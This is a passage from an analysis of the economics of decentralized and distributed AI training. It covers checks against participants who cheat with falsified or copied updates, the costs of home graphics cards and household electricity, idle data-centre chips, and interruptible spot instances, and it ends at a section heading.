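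Auditing also takes more work than the sample size suggests. To repeat step 78, an auditor needs the exact training state after step 77, and usually has to reconstruct it from an earlier checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, each check repeats 5.5 steps on average. Ten separate checks then take 55 steps, or 28% of the original work instead of 5%, although the extra steps get checked as well. Xia and colleagues tried to choose better samples by looking for unusual changes in the loss and the parameters. This cut auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the cheat skipped updates without leaving visible traces.

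Sampling works better as a deterrent. A participant who falsifies ten steps in every 200 has a 93% chance of being caught within five audits. In IOTA, a validator, the machine that checks other participants' work, secretly repeats part of a randomly chosen node's training, so nodes don't know when they are being checked. But by the time an audit exposes a cheat, the project may already have merged some of the false work. The damage can spread faster when nodes hold different layers of one replica, because each node's output is the next one's input. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a lightweight check for such pipelines, on the grounds that duplicating the work would slow them down too much.

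Volunteers in INTELLECT-2 used a model to generate answers, which are much easier to check. Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. A checker runs the finished answer through the model and compares the values, which is quick because the model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, measured 0.26 milliseconds of extra work per token for the machine that writes the answer and 81 milliseconds for the check. At 50 tokens a second, the extra work takes 1.3% of the writing machine's time.

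In their tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. It can't detect a participant who uses a small model to generate the text and the large one only to produce the recorded values. It also doesn't apply to training updates, so pre-training needs a different kind of check.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B didn't check whether nodes had carried out the prescribed computation. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, instead estimates how much each update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Each round has these steps:

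1. Every node trains on text assigned to it and uploads its compressed update to cloud storage before a deadline.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many of the nodes. It looks at whether the update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the node's parameters with its own to see whether the node's copy of the model is more than about three updates out of date. A node that fails loses a quarter of its current score.
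3. For a few randomly chosen nodes, five per round in the first run, the validator measures the model's loss on random text before and after a small step in the direction of the update. It ranks the nodes by how much the loss falls. A single result is very noisy, so the validator combines the rankings from many rounds into a rating, much as chess players get theirs.
4. The validator repeats the measurement on the text assigned to the node. An honest update should help more with this text than with random text. A copied one should not, because the copier never trained on it.
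5. The validator multiplies the rating by a running average of the results from step 4. The nodes with the highest scores get their updates merged, up to 15 in the first run and 20 in Covenant-72B. The scores also determine the nodes' pay.

Suppose two updates each lower the loss on random text by 0.003. The first lowers it by 0.005 on the assigned text, so its node gets a plus in that round. The second is a copy and lowers the loss by about the same amount on both texts. If its node keeps submitting copies, its pluses and minuses cancel out over many rounds and its score falls towards zero.

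Scoring is cheap because the validator only measures the loss and doesn't train. Even if the validator occupied a full server with eight B200s, it would add only about 4% to the cost of Covenant-72B's nodes. But scoring can't guarantee that the accepted work is harmless. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious updates may escape detection, and that one bad update can get through before its sender's score falls. They therefore scale the updates before merging so that none can dominate the average.

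Gauntlet also leaves the amount of computation uncertain. Nodes can raise their scores by training on more text than the default, and in the first run many probably did. The model matched a centrally trained one on three benchmarks, but Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that it had processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central run. It may therefore have needed between 17% less and 67% more computation.

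### Covenant-72B's accepted share

Covenant-72B's accepted share of 0.69 means that each merged update carried the expense of 24.4 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 1.44 nodes.

Much of the extra computation was deliberate. The project merged at most 20 updates per round, so at least 4.4 of the 7.5 updates it left out in an average round were over this limit, regardless of quality. The other three or so failed a check, scored poorly or were otherwise unusable. If the project had merged the same number of updates from only 20 active nodes, it would have accepted 85% of them, but it would have had no reserve to replace nodes that left. The factor of 1.44 assumes that every submitted update took a full round of computation, but a copied update takes almost none, so less computation may have been wasted than the factor implies.

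The table compares the cost of these methods. The last column gives the highest price at which a distributed chip-hour breaks even with a cluster chip-hour, using the computing share of 0.8 and quality ratio of 0.67 from the earlier example.

| Method | Cost compared with unchecked work | Break-even chip price |
|---|---|---|
| No checks and no rejected work | 1.0 | 54% |
| Repeating 10 of 200 steps, checkpoint every 10 steps | 1.3 | 42% |
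| Gauntlet in Covenant-72B, including spares and a validator | 1.5 | 36% |
| Everyone's work done twice | 2.0 | 27% |
| Everyone's work done three times | 3.0 | 18% |
| Verde, 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 | 3.3 | 16% |

The sampling row leaves out spare nodes and rejected work, so sampling's advantage over Gauntlet is smaller than it looks. Full duplication needs a discount of more than 70%, which makes it hard to justify on price alone.

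### Teutonic-I and the cost of losing

The network that produced Covenant-72B later replaced Gauntlet with a contest. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's information page, participants repeatedly tried to improve on the best version of a model with 8.6 billion parameters, using any data, hardware and training method. Each challenger and the current best version processed the same samples of text, and the challenger won only if its average loss was lower by more than 0.0015, with a margin for chance. Between June 2 and August 10, 2026, challengers won 203 of 2,163 comparisons.

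Teutonic-I therefore accepted 9.4% of challenges. A losing challenger added nothing to the model, however much its owner had spent on training it. Covenant-72B, by contrast, merged many updates from the same round, and a node left out of one round could contribute to the next.

The total cost includes the losers' computation because nobody could have known in advance which challenge would succeed. If each attempt costs $1,000, the average prize has to be at least $10,700, or participants as a group lose money and eventually stop. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reported that the reigning model's owner received all of the network's token rewards during the contest's test phase. Those rewards had to pay for the failed attempts too, unless the losers bore that cost.

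The organizers didn't record how much computing anyone used, so the true ratio of total to useful computation could be higher or lower than 10.7 to 1. Some losing entries may have been quick variations that took little training, which would lower the ratio. Some participants may also have trained several versions and submitted only the best, which would raise it. If each attempt used the same amount of computing, the 9.4% figure would lower the break-even chip price in the example above to 5%.

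That comparison is too harsh in one respect. Jacob Steeves, who created the contest, argued that the old system left participants few ways to improve the training, whereas the new one rewards better data and methods. Teutonic-I did well, scoring 75% on MMLU compared with 67% for the much larger Covenant-72B, although the organizers published neither the training data nor a check for leaked test questions. Searching for better methods is research, and AI companies also pay for failed experiments. Teutonic-I's full bill is therefore best compared with a company's budget for research and training, not with the cost of a final run like DeepSeek's.

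## Home graphics cards and household electricity

A distributed run needs cheap chips to make up for its losses. Millions of people already own a home graphics card and use it for only a few hours a day, but at US household prices, the card's electricity alone costs almost as much per FLOP as a hyperscale owner pays for chips, buildings, staff and power combined.

### What a home card costs in late 2026

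Nvidia's fastest home card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999. The shortage of memory chips has since made it far more expensive. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) put the price of a standard card at $5,090 at the start of September, up from about $4,900 shortly before. Later that month the card disappeared from US online shops and resellers asked as much as $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that prices at Newegg started at $6,599 when the card came back in mid-November.

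Prices have risen similarly in Europe. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) puts the lowest German price in September at more than €5,200, about 2.5 times the list price. Cheaper cards have also gone up. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries and reports a 35% price rise in three months.

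The table compares the RTX 5090 with the GB200, the data-centre chip used earlier to estimate a hyperscale owner's costs. Speeds, memory and power limits come from Nvidia's specifications. The GB200's price is its share of the price of a complete rack, and its total power includes its share of the power used by the rack's other equipment. The RTX 5090's total power includes 100 watts for the rest of the computer.

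| | RTX 5090 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $6,599 | about $41,700 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 186 GB |
| Peak speed, 16-bit training | 0.21 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Power limit of the chip or card | 575 watts | 1,200 watts |
| Power with the rest of the machine | 675 watts | about 2,040 watts |
| Price per 10^12 FLOP/s of peak speed | $31 | $17 |

At its list price, the home card would cost less than $10 per 10^12 FLOP/s, well below the GB200. At $6,599, it costs almost twice as much per FLOP/s as the GB200. The rack price dates from 2025 and has probably risen too, but it would have to rise by almost 90% for the two to cost the same per FLOP/s.

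Published comparisons often make home cards look twice as fast as they are in training. During training, a chip multiplies pairs of 16-bit numbers and normally keeps the running sum of the products in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Data-centre chips do this at full speed, but Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards run at half speed. *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the older RTX 4090 at 330 trillion FLOP/s, slightly ahead of the A100, a data-centre chip, at 312 trillion. The A100 reaches its figure with 32-bit sums, whereas the RTX 4090's peak with 32-bit sums is only 165 trillion.

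### The electricity cost of 10^18 FLOP

The electricity cost of a computation depends on power, price and speed:

electricity cost per 10^18 FLOP = kilowatts × price per kWh ÷ (FLOP done in an hour ÷ 10^18)

The comparison below assumes rounded average prices for 2026. In the United States, households pay 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial customers pay 9 cents. In Germany, households pay the equivalent of 43 US cents and industrial customers 20 cents. The home cards run at an MFU of 30% and the data-centre chips at 40%. The data-centre figures include 33% extra for cooling and other overhead, as in the earlier estimate of an owner's costs.

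| Chip | Kilowatts, everything included | FLOP per hour | Cost in the US | Cost in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 at home | 0.55 | 1.8 × 10^17 | $0.55 | $1.33 |
| RTX 5090 at home | 0.675 | 2.3 × 10^17 | $0.54 | $1.28 |
| H100 in a data centre | 1.7 | 1.4 × 10^18 | $0.11 | $0.24 |
| GB200 in a data centre | 2.7 | 3.6 × 10^18 | $0.07 | $0.15 |

The RTX 4090 uses about 45 cents' worth of electricity, not counting the rest of the computer. The RTX 5090 is faster but draws proportionally more power, so a newer home card barely lowers the electricity bill for a given amount of training.

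In the United States, the RTX 5090 costs about eight times as much to power as the GB200 for the same computation. Higher household electricity prices account for a factor of two, and the RTX 5090's lower model FLOP utilization (MFU) adds a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of three comes from the hardware, since the GB200 does more arithmetic per watt even after counting the power used to cool it.

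Owners can narrow the gap a little by lowering the card's power limit, since the last few per cent of speed take a lot of power. If lowering the limit by 30% reduces speed by 10%, the RTX 5090's electricity cost falls from 54 to 44 cents. In hot weather, an air conditioner that removes three units of heat per unit of electricity adds a third to the bill, about the same as the data-centre overhead assumed here.

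### Buying a card and lending one out

Suppose someone in the United States buys an RTX 5090 to train models and spends another $1,400 on the rest of the computer, for a total of $8,000. On the terms used for the hyperscale owner's servers, the machine costs 24 cents an hour, and electricity adds 12 cents. At 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per hour, 10^18 FLOP cost $1.60 before any losses from distribution, compared with 65 cents for the hyperscale owner. Even if the buyer got the card at list price, 10^18 FLOP would cost 99 cents.

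For an owner who already has the machine, the only costs of training are electricity and wear. Wear is hard to estimate, but if a year of continuous training raises the chance that the card fails by three percentage points, the expected loss on a $6,599 card is $198 a year, or 2.3 cents an hour. That is 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP. Electricity brings the total to about 64 cents per 10^18 FLOP, almost exactly the hyperscale owner's full cost.

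The idle card therefore has almost no room for losses. To find the lowest product of computing share, accepted share and quality ratio at which it still breaks even, divide its cost by the cluster's:

0.637 ÷ 0.65 = 0.98

A combined loss of 2% eliminates the advantage. If the computer would have been on anyway, only the extra electricity counts. Subtracting 80 watts for an idling computer lowers the threshold to 0.88, but no published decentralized run has come close to that.

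The idle card looks better if the alternative is renting. At the October 2026 price of H100s from smaller cloud companies, 10^18 useful FLOP cost $2.04, so the idle card could lose up to 69% of its computation before it cost more than renting. The last column below uses the product of 0.375 from the earlier example.

| Owner of an RTX 5090 | Cost before losses | Break-even product against a hyperscale owner | Break-even product against rented H100s | Cost with a product of 0.375 |
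|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, buys at $6,599 | $1.60 | none | 0.79 | $4.27 |
| US, buys at list price | $0.99 | none | 0.49 | $2.64 |
| US, already owns the card | $0.64 | 0.98 | 0.31 | $1.70 |
| Germany, already owns the card | $1.38 | none | 0.68 | $3.69 |

"None" means that the card costs more than the cluster even if nothing goes to waste.

The 0.375 comes from runs on servers, and home cards would probably do worse. A 32 GB card can hold a full replica of at most 2 billion parameters. Splitting a larger model across cards requires compressing its activations, which raised the computation needed by a factor of about 1.6 in the small-model experiment described earlier. With this extra computation, the US owner's cost rises from $1.70 to $2.72, which is more than renting H100s costs.

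Two assumptions could shift the result in the home card's favour. With an MFU of 50% instead of 30%, the idle US card would cost 38 cents before losses, and a combined loss of up to 41% would still keep it within the hyperscale owner's 65 cents. Some clusters also run less efficiently than the 65-cent figure assumes. Beam, for example, would have cost about $2.10 per 10^18 FLOP at an owner's prices. Idle cards with a product of 0.375 would have been cheaper than Beam, but cards with the extra loss from compressed activations would not.

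Owners may also want more than the marginal cost, because they could rent the card to another customer. A training project would have to match that customer's offer. Liu and colleagues put the rent of an RTX 4090 at 29 cents an hour in 2025, about three times its electricity cost at US household prices. At an MFU of 30%, that rent comes to $1.63 per 10^18 FLOP. The marginal-cost figure applies only to cards with no better use and to owners who don't expect a profit.

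### Winter heat and rooftop solar

The case for training at home is strongest when the room needs heating and would otherwise rely on an electric heater. Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat in the room, so the computer replaces the heater one for one and the electricity for training is effectively free. The only remaining cost is the 10 cents for wear, and the card can lose 85% of its computation before it costs more per useful FLOP than a hyperscale cluster.

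Most heating is cheaper than an electric heater, which makes the saving smaller. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity would provide the same heat for a third of the price. The computer then saves only 18 of the 54 cents spent on its electricity, and the net cost including wear is 46 cents. Gas heating gives a similar result. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour of gas and a boiler efficiency of 90%, the computer's heat is worth 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 31% of the price of the electricity.

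The card is also cheap to run only when the house needs heat. If a house with electric heaters needs heat for five months of the year and the card trains all year, the card's average electricity cost falls only from 54 to 31 cents. A project could pause such machines in spring, but it would then have to replace them with others or finish the training run in one winter.

Using surplus rooftop solar power for training costs a household what it would have been paid for feeding that power into the grid. For a US household that gets the full retail price for its surplus, solar power is therefore no cheaper than grid power. In Germany, owners of new small systems receive roughly 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about a fifth of the household price. At that rate, 10^18 FLOP cost 27 cents in electricity, or 37 cents including wear, so the card can lose 43% of its computation and still match the hyperscale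 owner's cost per useful FLOP.

| Owner of an RTX 5090, already paid for | Cost before losses | Break-even product against a hyperscale owner | Cost with a product of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, replaces an electric heater | $0.10 | 0.15 | $0.27 |
| US, replaces heat from a heat pump | $0.46 | 0.70 | $1.22 |
| Germany, uses surplus solar power | $0.37 | 0.57 | $0.98 |

Solar surpluses are available for only part of the day and are rare in winter. This matters little to someone who already owns the card, but it makes buying one uneconomical. If the $8,000 machine trains for 2,000 hours a year instead of 8,760, its purchase cost per hour rises from 24 cents to $1.06. 10^18 FLOP then cost $4.93, including the cheap electricity but before any losses. The same applies to a buyer who trains only in winter.

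### Cheap cards in a single server

Gaming cards can save money even when the work is not spread over the internet. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a server with eight RTX 4090s, rented for $2.32 an hour, with one that had eight A800s and cost $8.16 an hour. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for export to China. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, training existing models further on new examples.

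Ordinary training software wastes much of a gaming server's speed. The cards have little memory, and the connections between them carry less than a fifth as much data as those between data-centre chips. Software can keep the model in the server's main memory and load a few layers onto the cards at a time, but earlier systems tied each group of layers to a particular card. Some groups take longer than others, so cards that finished early had to wait, which wasted up to 30% of the time.

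Luo and colleagues' RoundPipe software lets any card compute any group of layers. The next card in line takes the next group as soon as the needed data is ready. RoundPipe also groups layers differently for the forward and backward passes, since the backward pass takes longer per layer. It loads parameters while the cards are computing. In simulations based on measured layer times, these methods reduced the time lost to uneven work and waiting to less than 4.5%. On the RTX 4090 server, RoundPipe trained models of up to 32 billion parameters 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software.

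Luo and colleagues report that the RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of existing systems on the A800s, at 28% of the rent. Their cost per token is therefore at most 0.28 ÷ 0.76 = 37% of the A800 figure. RoundPipe also sped up some models on the A800s, but the RTX 4090 server was still cheaper per token for every model. Its rent could rise to $6.20 an hour before it lost its cost advantage over the existing A800 systems.

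If the A800s ran at an MFU of 40%, they would cost about $2.27 per 10^18 FLOP, and the RTX 4090s would cost 85 cents or less. That is at most 20 cents more than the hyperscale owner's 65 cents, and it includes the landlord's electricity and profit. The same assumption would imply an MFU of at least 57% for the RTX 4090s, so the 30% assumed for home computers may be too low for a card in a powerful server.

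The rent probably doesn't reflect the latest shortage, though. It works out to 29 cents per card, the same price Liu and colleagues gave for 2025, and new cards have become much more expensive since. The server also had 800 GB of main memory available. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model took at least 650 GB of it, far more than a gaming PC has.

The main limitation is how much computation eight cards can do. At the speed estimated above, they would need about two and a half years to do the computation used for INTELLECT-1 and 20 years for Covenant-72B. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, so a small company can get most of the savings from cheap cards without the losses of distributed training. Luo and colleagues suggest ways to connect several servers but didn't test them.

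Liu and colleagues also tried to fit larger models onto gaming cards, using block coordinate descent, which trains a third of the parameters at a time and freezes the rest. The frozen parameters need no gradients or optimizer data. The researchers report that this cut the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model to about 2.6% of the cost of ordinary training on the same RTX 4090s. The saving is that large mostly because ordinary training runs so badly on cards with too little memory. On A100s and A800s, the method cost about 33% as much as ordinary training. The tests of larger models used small datasets, so they are weak evidence that the method would preserve quality in a full pre-training run.

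Since late 2017, Nvidia's licence for GeForce drivers, the software that operates its gaming cards, has excluded use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop research below data-centre scale. A university laboratory or a small office can therefore run a server of gaming cards with little worry, but a cloud company that fills a data centre with RTX 4090s takes a legal risk. The clause doesn't cover cards in people's homes, so networks of home computers can use cards that cloud companies can't put in their data centres without breaching the licence.

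### What schemes for idle PCs pay

Several companies already pay people for the use of their idle PCs, mostly to run finished models (inference). Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two new marketplaces, from Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Texas, and an established one, Salad, which lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. The article's description of the pay as close to the minimum wage can't be literal, because the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, about 25 times the hourly rent of an RTX 4090 in the RoundPipe comparison.

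Neither FAR Labs nor Salad promises a fixed hourly rate, so owners bear the risk that their PCs get little work. FAR Labs pays by the number of tokens a card processes, by bank transfer or in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Salad's users could exchange their earnings for games, gift cards and subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *PC gamers invited to build the world's largest supercomputer*.

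In a patent document published on November 5, 2026, Microsoft proposes splitting AI training into small tasks for gaming PCs, laptops and phones with spare capacity. TechRadar's *'That'll definitely bring in the year of the Linux desktop'* says Microsoft has received the patent, while IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) calls it a proposed one. Microsoft could use the system itself or act as a middleman for other AI companies. Owners might receive store credit or access to advanced AI models, according to *Un brevet de Microsoft décrit une rémunération pour l'entraînement d'IA*, but Microsoft hasn't said how much.

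The earlier figures give a rough estimate of what such a scheme could afford. In the United States, an RTX 5090 that trains for 20 hours a day uses about $73 of electricity a month and performs 1.36 × 10^20 FLOP in that time. With a product of 0.375, a company with its own efficient cluster could do the same useful work for $33, so it would have no reason to pay the card's owner enough to cover the electricity. A company that rents H100s would pay about $104 for that work, which leaves up to $31 a month after electricity for wear on the card, the owner's profit and the operator's costs.

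Microsoft can pay less by compensating owners with store credit, because a game or subscription worth $50 to the customer may cost the company much less to provide. Some owners may also not notice the increase in their electricity bills, which would lower what Microsoft has to pay them. The household uses the same amount of electricity in either case.

Interruptions also disrupt training more than inference. FAR Labs stops inference as soon as the owner starts using the PC, and at worst another machine has to repeat an answer. In training, the node may lose everything it has done since the last exchange. Salad's chief executive has said that most gaming PCs sit unused for 22 hours a day. If the owner interrupts a training run three times in those 22 hours and rounds last 40 minutes, the node loses about an hour of work. After each interruption, it also has to download the current state of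 its part of the model. For 1 billion parameters, that is about 16 gigabytes, which takes 11 minutes at 200 megabits per second. The lost work and the downloads together take up about 7% of the available time.

SPAN, a San Francisco start-up, wants to put its own data-centre hardware in people's homes. According to Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026), it offers hosts backup batteries and subsidized electricity and internet access, and has planned a trial in 100 homes. Each unit contains 16 Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 server cards with 96 GB of memory each. Together they can hold a full replica of a model with up to about 96 billion parameters, not counting intermediate results, so a unit could take part in DiLoCo training without splitting the model across homes.

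SPAN aims to use spare capacity in household power connections and avoid the wait for a new data centre. The 16 cards draw up to 600 watts each, or 9.6 kilowatts in total. Paying household instead of industrial prices would add about $7,600 a year to the electricity bill. But at $12 million per megawatt, data-centre space for the same cards would cost $115,000, or about $15,100 a year over 15 years with a 10% return. Avoiding that expense would save $7,500 a year after the higher electricity bill, which has to cover the unit's enclosure and cooling, its installation, repair visits and whatever the host receives.

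Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, says that the benefits of putting hardware in homes have to outweigh the economies of scale of ordinary data centres. For example, a technician can replace dozens of cards a day in one building but may need half a day to reach a single home. SPAN's units could still be worthwhile for a company that can't get a grid connection for years, although it would be paying to get computing capacity sooner, not more cheaply.

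## Spare data-centre chips and runs split across sites

Data-centre operators have two reasons to spread out training, neither of which applies to home users. Some of their chips are idle for part of the day, and using them can make training cheaper because an idle chip costs little more to run than its electricity. Operators also struggle to get enough power at one site, and splitting a run across sites mainly lets them start large runs sooner.

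### Training as filler work

Companies that run AI models for customers need enough chips for the busiest moments, so some chips are idle the rest of the time. Macrocosmos' *The Case for Liquid Training* proposes filling these gaps with training that can pause at any moment, run on mixed chips and tolerate slow connections. In its example, a fleet's productive use rises from 60% to 85%. This spreads the same fixed costs over more productive hours, so the fixed cost per productive hour falls by about 29% (1 − 60/85).

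The example leaves out electricity. In the earlier estimate for a GB200 cluster, fixed costs came to $1.96 per chip-hour and electricity to 24 cents. At those rates, raising productive use from 60% to 85% would lower the cost of a productive hour from $3.51 to $2.55, a drop of 27%.

An hour of filler training also counts as a full productive hour only if no work is wasted. If the product of computing share, accepted share and quality ratio is 0.375, as in the earlier example, the extra 25 percentage points of use count as only about 9, and the fixed cost falls by 14% instead of 30%. A company that trains on its own machines should do much better, because it doesn't have to check strangers' work and needs only about 6% more computation to train a large model with four replicas. If the product is 0.9, the fixed cost falls by 27%.

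The saving on the training itself can be far larger. If nobody else wants the idle hours, the only extra cost is electricity, which is about 7 cents per 10^18 FLOP on a GB200. The company could waste 90% of the computation and still roughly match a hyperscale owner's full cost of 65 cents.

Modal, a cloud company, keeps spare chips running so that customers can start jobs in less than a second. Mancuso's *Recycling the World Computer* presents early results from training language models on these spare chips with a fault-tolerant version of DiLoCo. Google is studying ways to use idle chips across its data centres worldwide, according to Miller's *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (2026).

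Google's researchers tested the idea in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent groups of chips and added up to 12 more groups from time to time, to imitate a cycle of busy days and quiet nights. Every run used the same total computation, half of it in periods with extra chips. If the extra chips lost no time when they joined or left, the training time compared with a run without them would be:

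relative time = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + extra chips ÷ permanent chips)

| Extra chips | Time by the formula | Decoupled DiLoCo | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo sped up almost in proportion to the number of extra chips, with no visible loss of model quality. Ordinary training took longer with 25% more chips than with no extra chips, because it had to pause to copy the model to the new groups and then exchange gradients over longer distances. Extra chips save money only if they cost less per hour than the permanent ones, because Decoupled DiLoCo needed about the same number of chip-hours with or without them, and ordinary training needed more with them.

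Idle hours on data-centre chips are seldom free, because other jobs can use them too. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent uses the gaps between customers' requests to run trained models on less urgent work, such as processing documents. On 8,054 chips, this raised average utilization by 34.6% and saved 2,170 chips. The system pauses the background work within a millisecond when a customer's request arrives.

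Training is poorly suited to such short gaps. It needs about eight times as much memory per parameter as running a finished model, and the customers' model already takes up part of the chip's memory. Training is better suited to whole machines that stay free for hours, such as those in Modal's reserve. Even then, the owner gives up the revenue from any other interruptible job that could have run, so electricity alone is the right price only when there is no such job.

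Older chips are another source of spare capacity. Douillard points out that mixing chip generations in one run keeps old hardware useful for longer. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so on the earlier assumptions an A100 uses about 22 cents' worth of electricity per 10^18 FLOP. This is a third of the hyperscale owner's full cost but three times what a GB200 uses. In a data centre that can't get more power, newer chips could do three times as much computation with the power that A100s use, so old chips are a bargain only where there is spare power.

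### What interruptible chips cost in 2026

Cloud companies also sell their idle capacity as "spot" machines, which cost less because the company can take them back at short notice. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* advertises savings of up to 90% and a historical average interruption frequency below 5%. Those figures cover all types of machine, and AI chips do worse. Introl's *Spot Instances and Preemptible GPUs* puts the chance of interruption at 0.8% per hour for the old V100, 2.3% for the A100 and 4.1% for the H100. Discounts reach 91% on V100s but rarely exceed 75% on H100s. Introl is a vendor and the origin of its data is unclear, so these rates are only a rough guide.

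A large discount from a high list price can still leave a high price. In August 2026, Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, listed a spot H100 at Google for $3.69 an hour and its own H100, with no risk of interruption, for $3.38. Spheron had an interest in this comparison, but the average price paid at neoclouds in October was even lower, at $2.74. Spheron also listed discounts of roughly 70–80% at Microsoft's Azure, which would bring an H100 down from Azure's October list price of $6.98 to between $1.40 and $2.09.

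The table compares these prices with the earlier benchmarks of 65 cents per 10^18 FLOP for a hyperscale owner and $2.04 for rented H100s. It assumes an MFU of 40%.

| Source of chips | Dollars per chip-hour | Dollars per 10^18 FLOP before losses | Break-even product against a hyperscale owner | Break-even product against rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle GB200, electricity only | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
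| Idle A100, electricity only | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Spot H100 at Azure, 70–80% off | 1.40–2.09 | 0.98–1.47 | none | 0.48–0.72 |
| Spot H100 at Google | 3.69 | 2.59 | none | none |

Only companies that own idle chips can undercut a hyperscale cluster. A project that rents spot chips can at best undercut other renters, and only while it can find a deep discount. Such discounts depend on weak demand. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported a rush for GPUs at both large and small cloud companies, so they had little reason to sell the same chips cheaply.

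### How much time interruptions cost

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of interruptible training across regions in *SkyNomad*. For two weeks, they tracked the availability of 16 spot machines, each with one H100, in 13 Google Cloud zones. A job that needed all 16 at once would have run for a median of less than an hour before an interruption in one zone and more than 20 hours in another. Machines in the more reliable zone cost almost the full price, about four times as much as in the cheapest zone. A zone in the eastern United States had chips at night but not during the day. Zones rarely ran out at the same time, so at least one nearly always had capacity.

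The SkyNomad software takes advantage of this by moving a job from region to region. It regularly checks where machines are available, predicts how long they will last and compares the expected saving with the cost of moving. If the deadline gets too close, it switches to ordinary machines. Li and colleagues tested it on three fine-tuning jobs on Amazon's cloud, each with 30 hours of computation and a 45-hour deadline. The jobs cost 10–55% less than with the best spot method limited to one region, even after counting the fees for moving data, which made up as much as 16% of the total. Copying a 500-gigabyte checkpoint costs about $10 from the United States to Europe, but about $40 from Asia to the United States.

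Flexible deadlines lower the cost even more. In simulations based on the H100 data, a 100-hour job cost $4,000 to $5,000 if it had to finish in 100 hours and $420 if it could take 200. With a 150-hour deadline, access to eight regions instead of one cut the cost from almost $3,000 to about $700.

SkyNomad runs a job in only one region at a time, so it avoids the losses of distributed training. A run too large for any single region's spare capacity has to use several regions at once, which makes interruptions a bigger problem.

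Suppose a job uses 16 machines that have to work together. At Introl's rate for H100s, the cloud company takes back one of them about every 90 minutes. Thunder Compute, another rental company, says Google's cloud gives 30 seconds' warning and Amazon's gives two minutes. That is often too short to save the state of training. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) gives a checkpoint size of 180 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and uploading that in 30 seconds would take a 48-gigabit-per-second connection. The job therefore has to go back to its last regular checkpoint. If it saves one every half hour and needs six minutes to restart, it loses an average of 21 minutes per interruption, or 23% of its time.

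DiLoCo can reduce this loss because an interruption stops only one replica. But training with more replicas takes more computation to reach the same quality. The table combines the two effects, using the extra computation from the experiments described earlier, which was about 6% for four replicas of a large model and 40% for 16 replicas of a small one with the best optimizer.

| Replicas | Machines per replica | Time lost to interruptions | Extra computation for equal quality | Share of computation that is useful |
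|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 23% | none | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 6% | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.5% | 40% | 0.70 |

Four replicas do best here, although a large model might lose less with 16 than the small one did. At a share of 0.89, the Azure spot chips would cost $1.10 to $1.65 per 10^18 useful FLOP, or 19–46% less than ordinary rented H100s. Waiting for data and for replacement machines would reduce this saving. Interruptions come in bursts, so a project that can pause during them would lose less. In one zone, Li and colleagues found that 90% of the interruptions over 15 days fell within 85 hours.

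Reinforcement learning suits interruptible chips better than pre-training does, because the machines that generate answers don't need to stay synchronised. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the training step on reserved H100s and moved much of the generation to spot machines. When a spot machine became unavailable, another continued its unfinished answers from the last token received. For models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the system processed 28–49% more tokens per dollar than one that used only on-demand chips. This lowers the cost per token by 22–33%, much less than the advertised spot discounts, because the reserved chips still cost full price.

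### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

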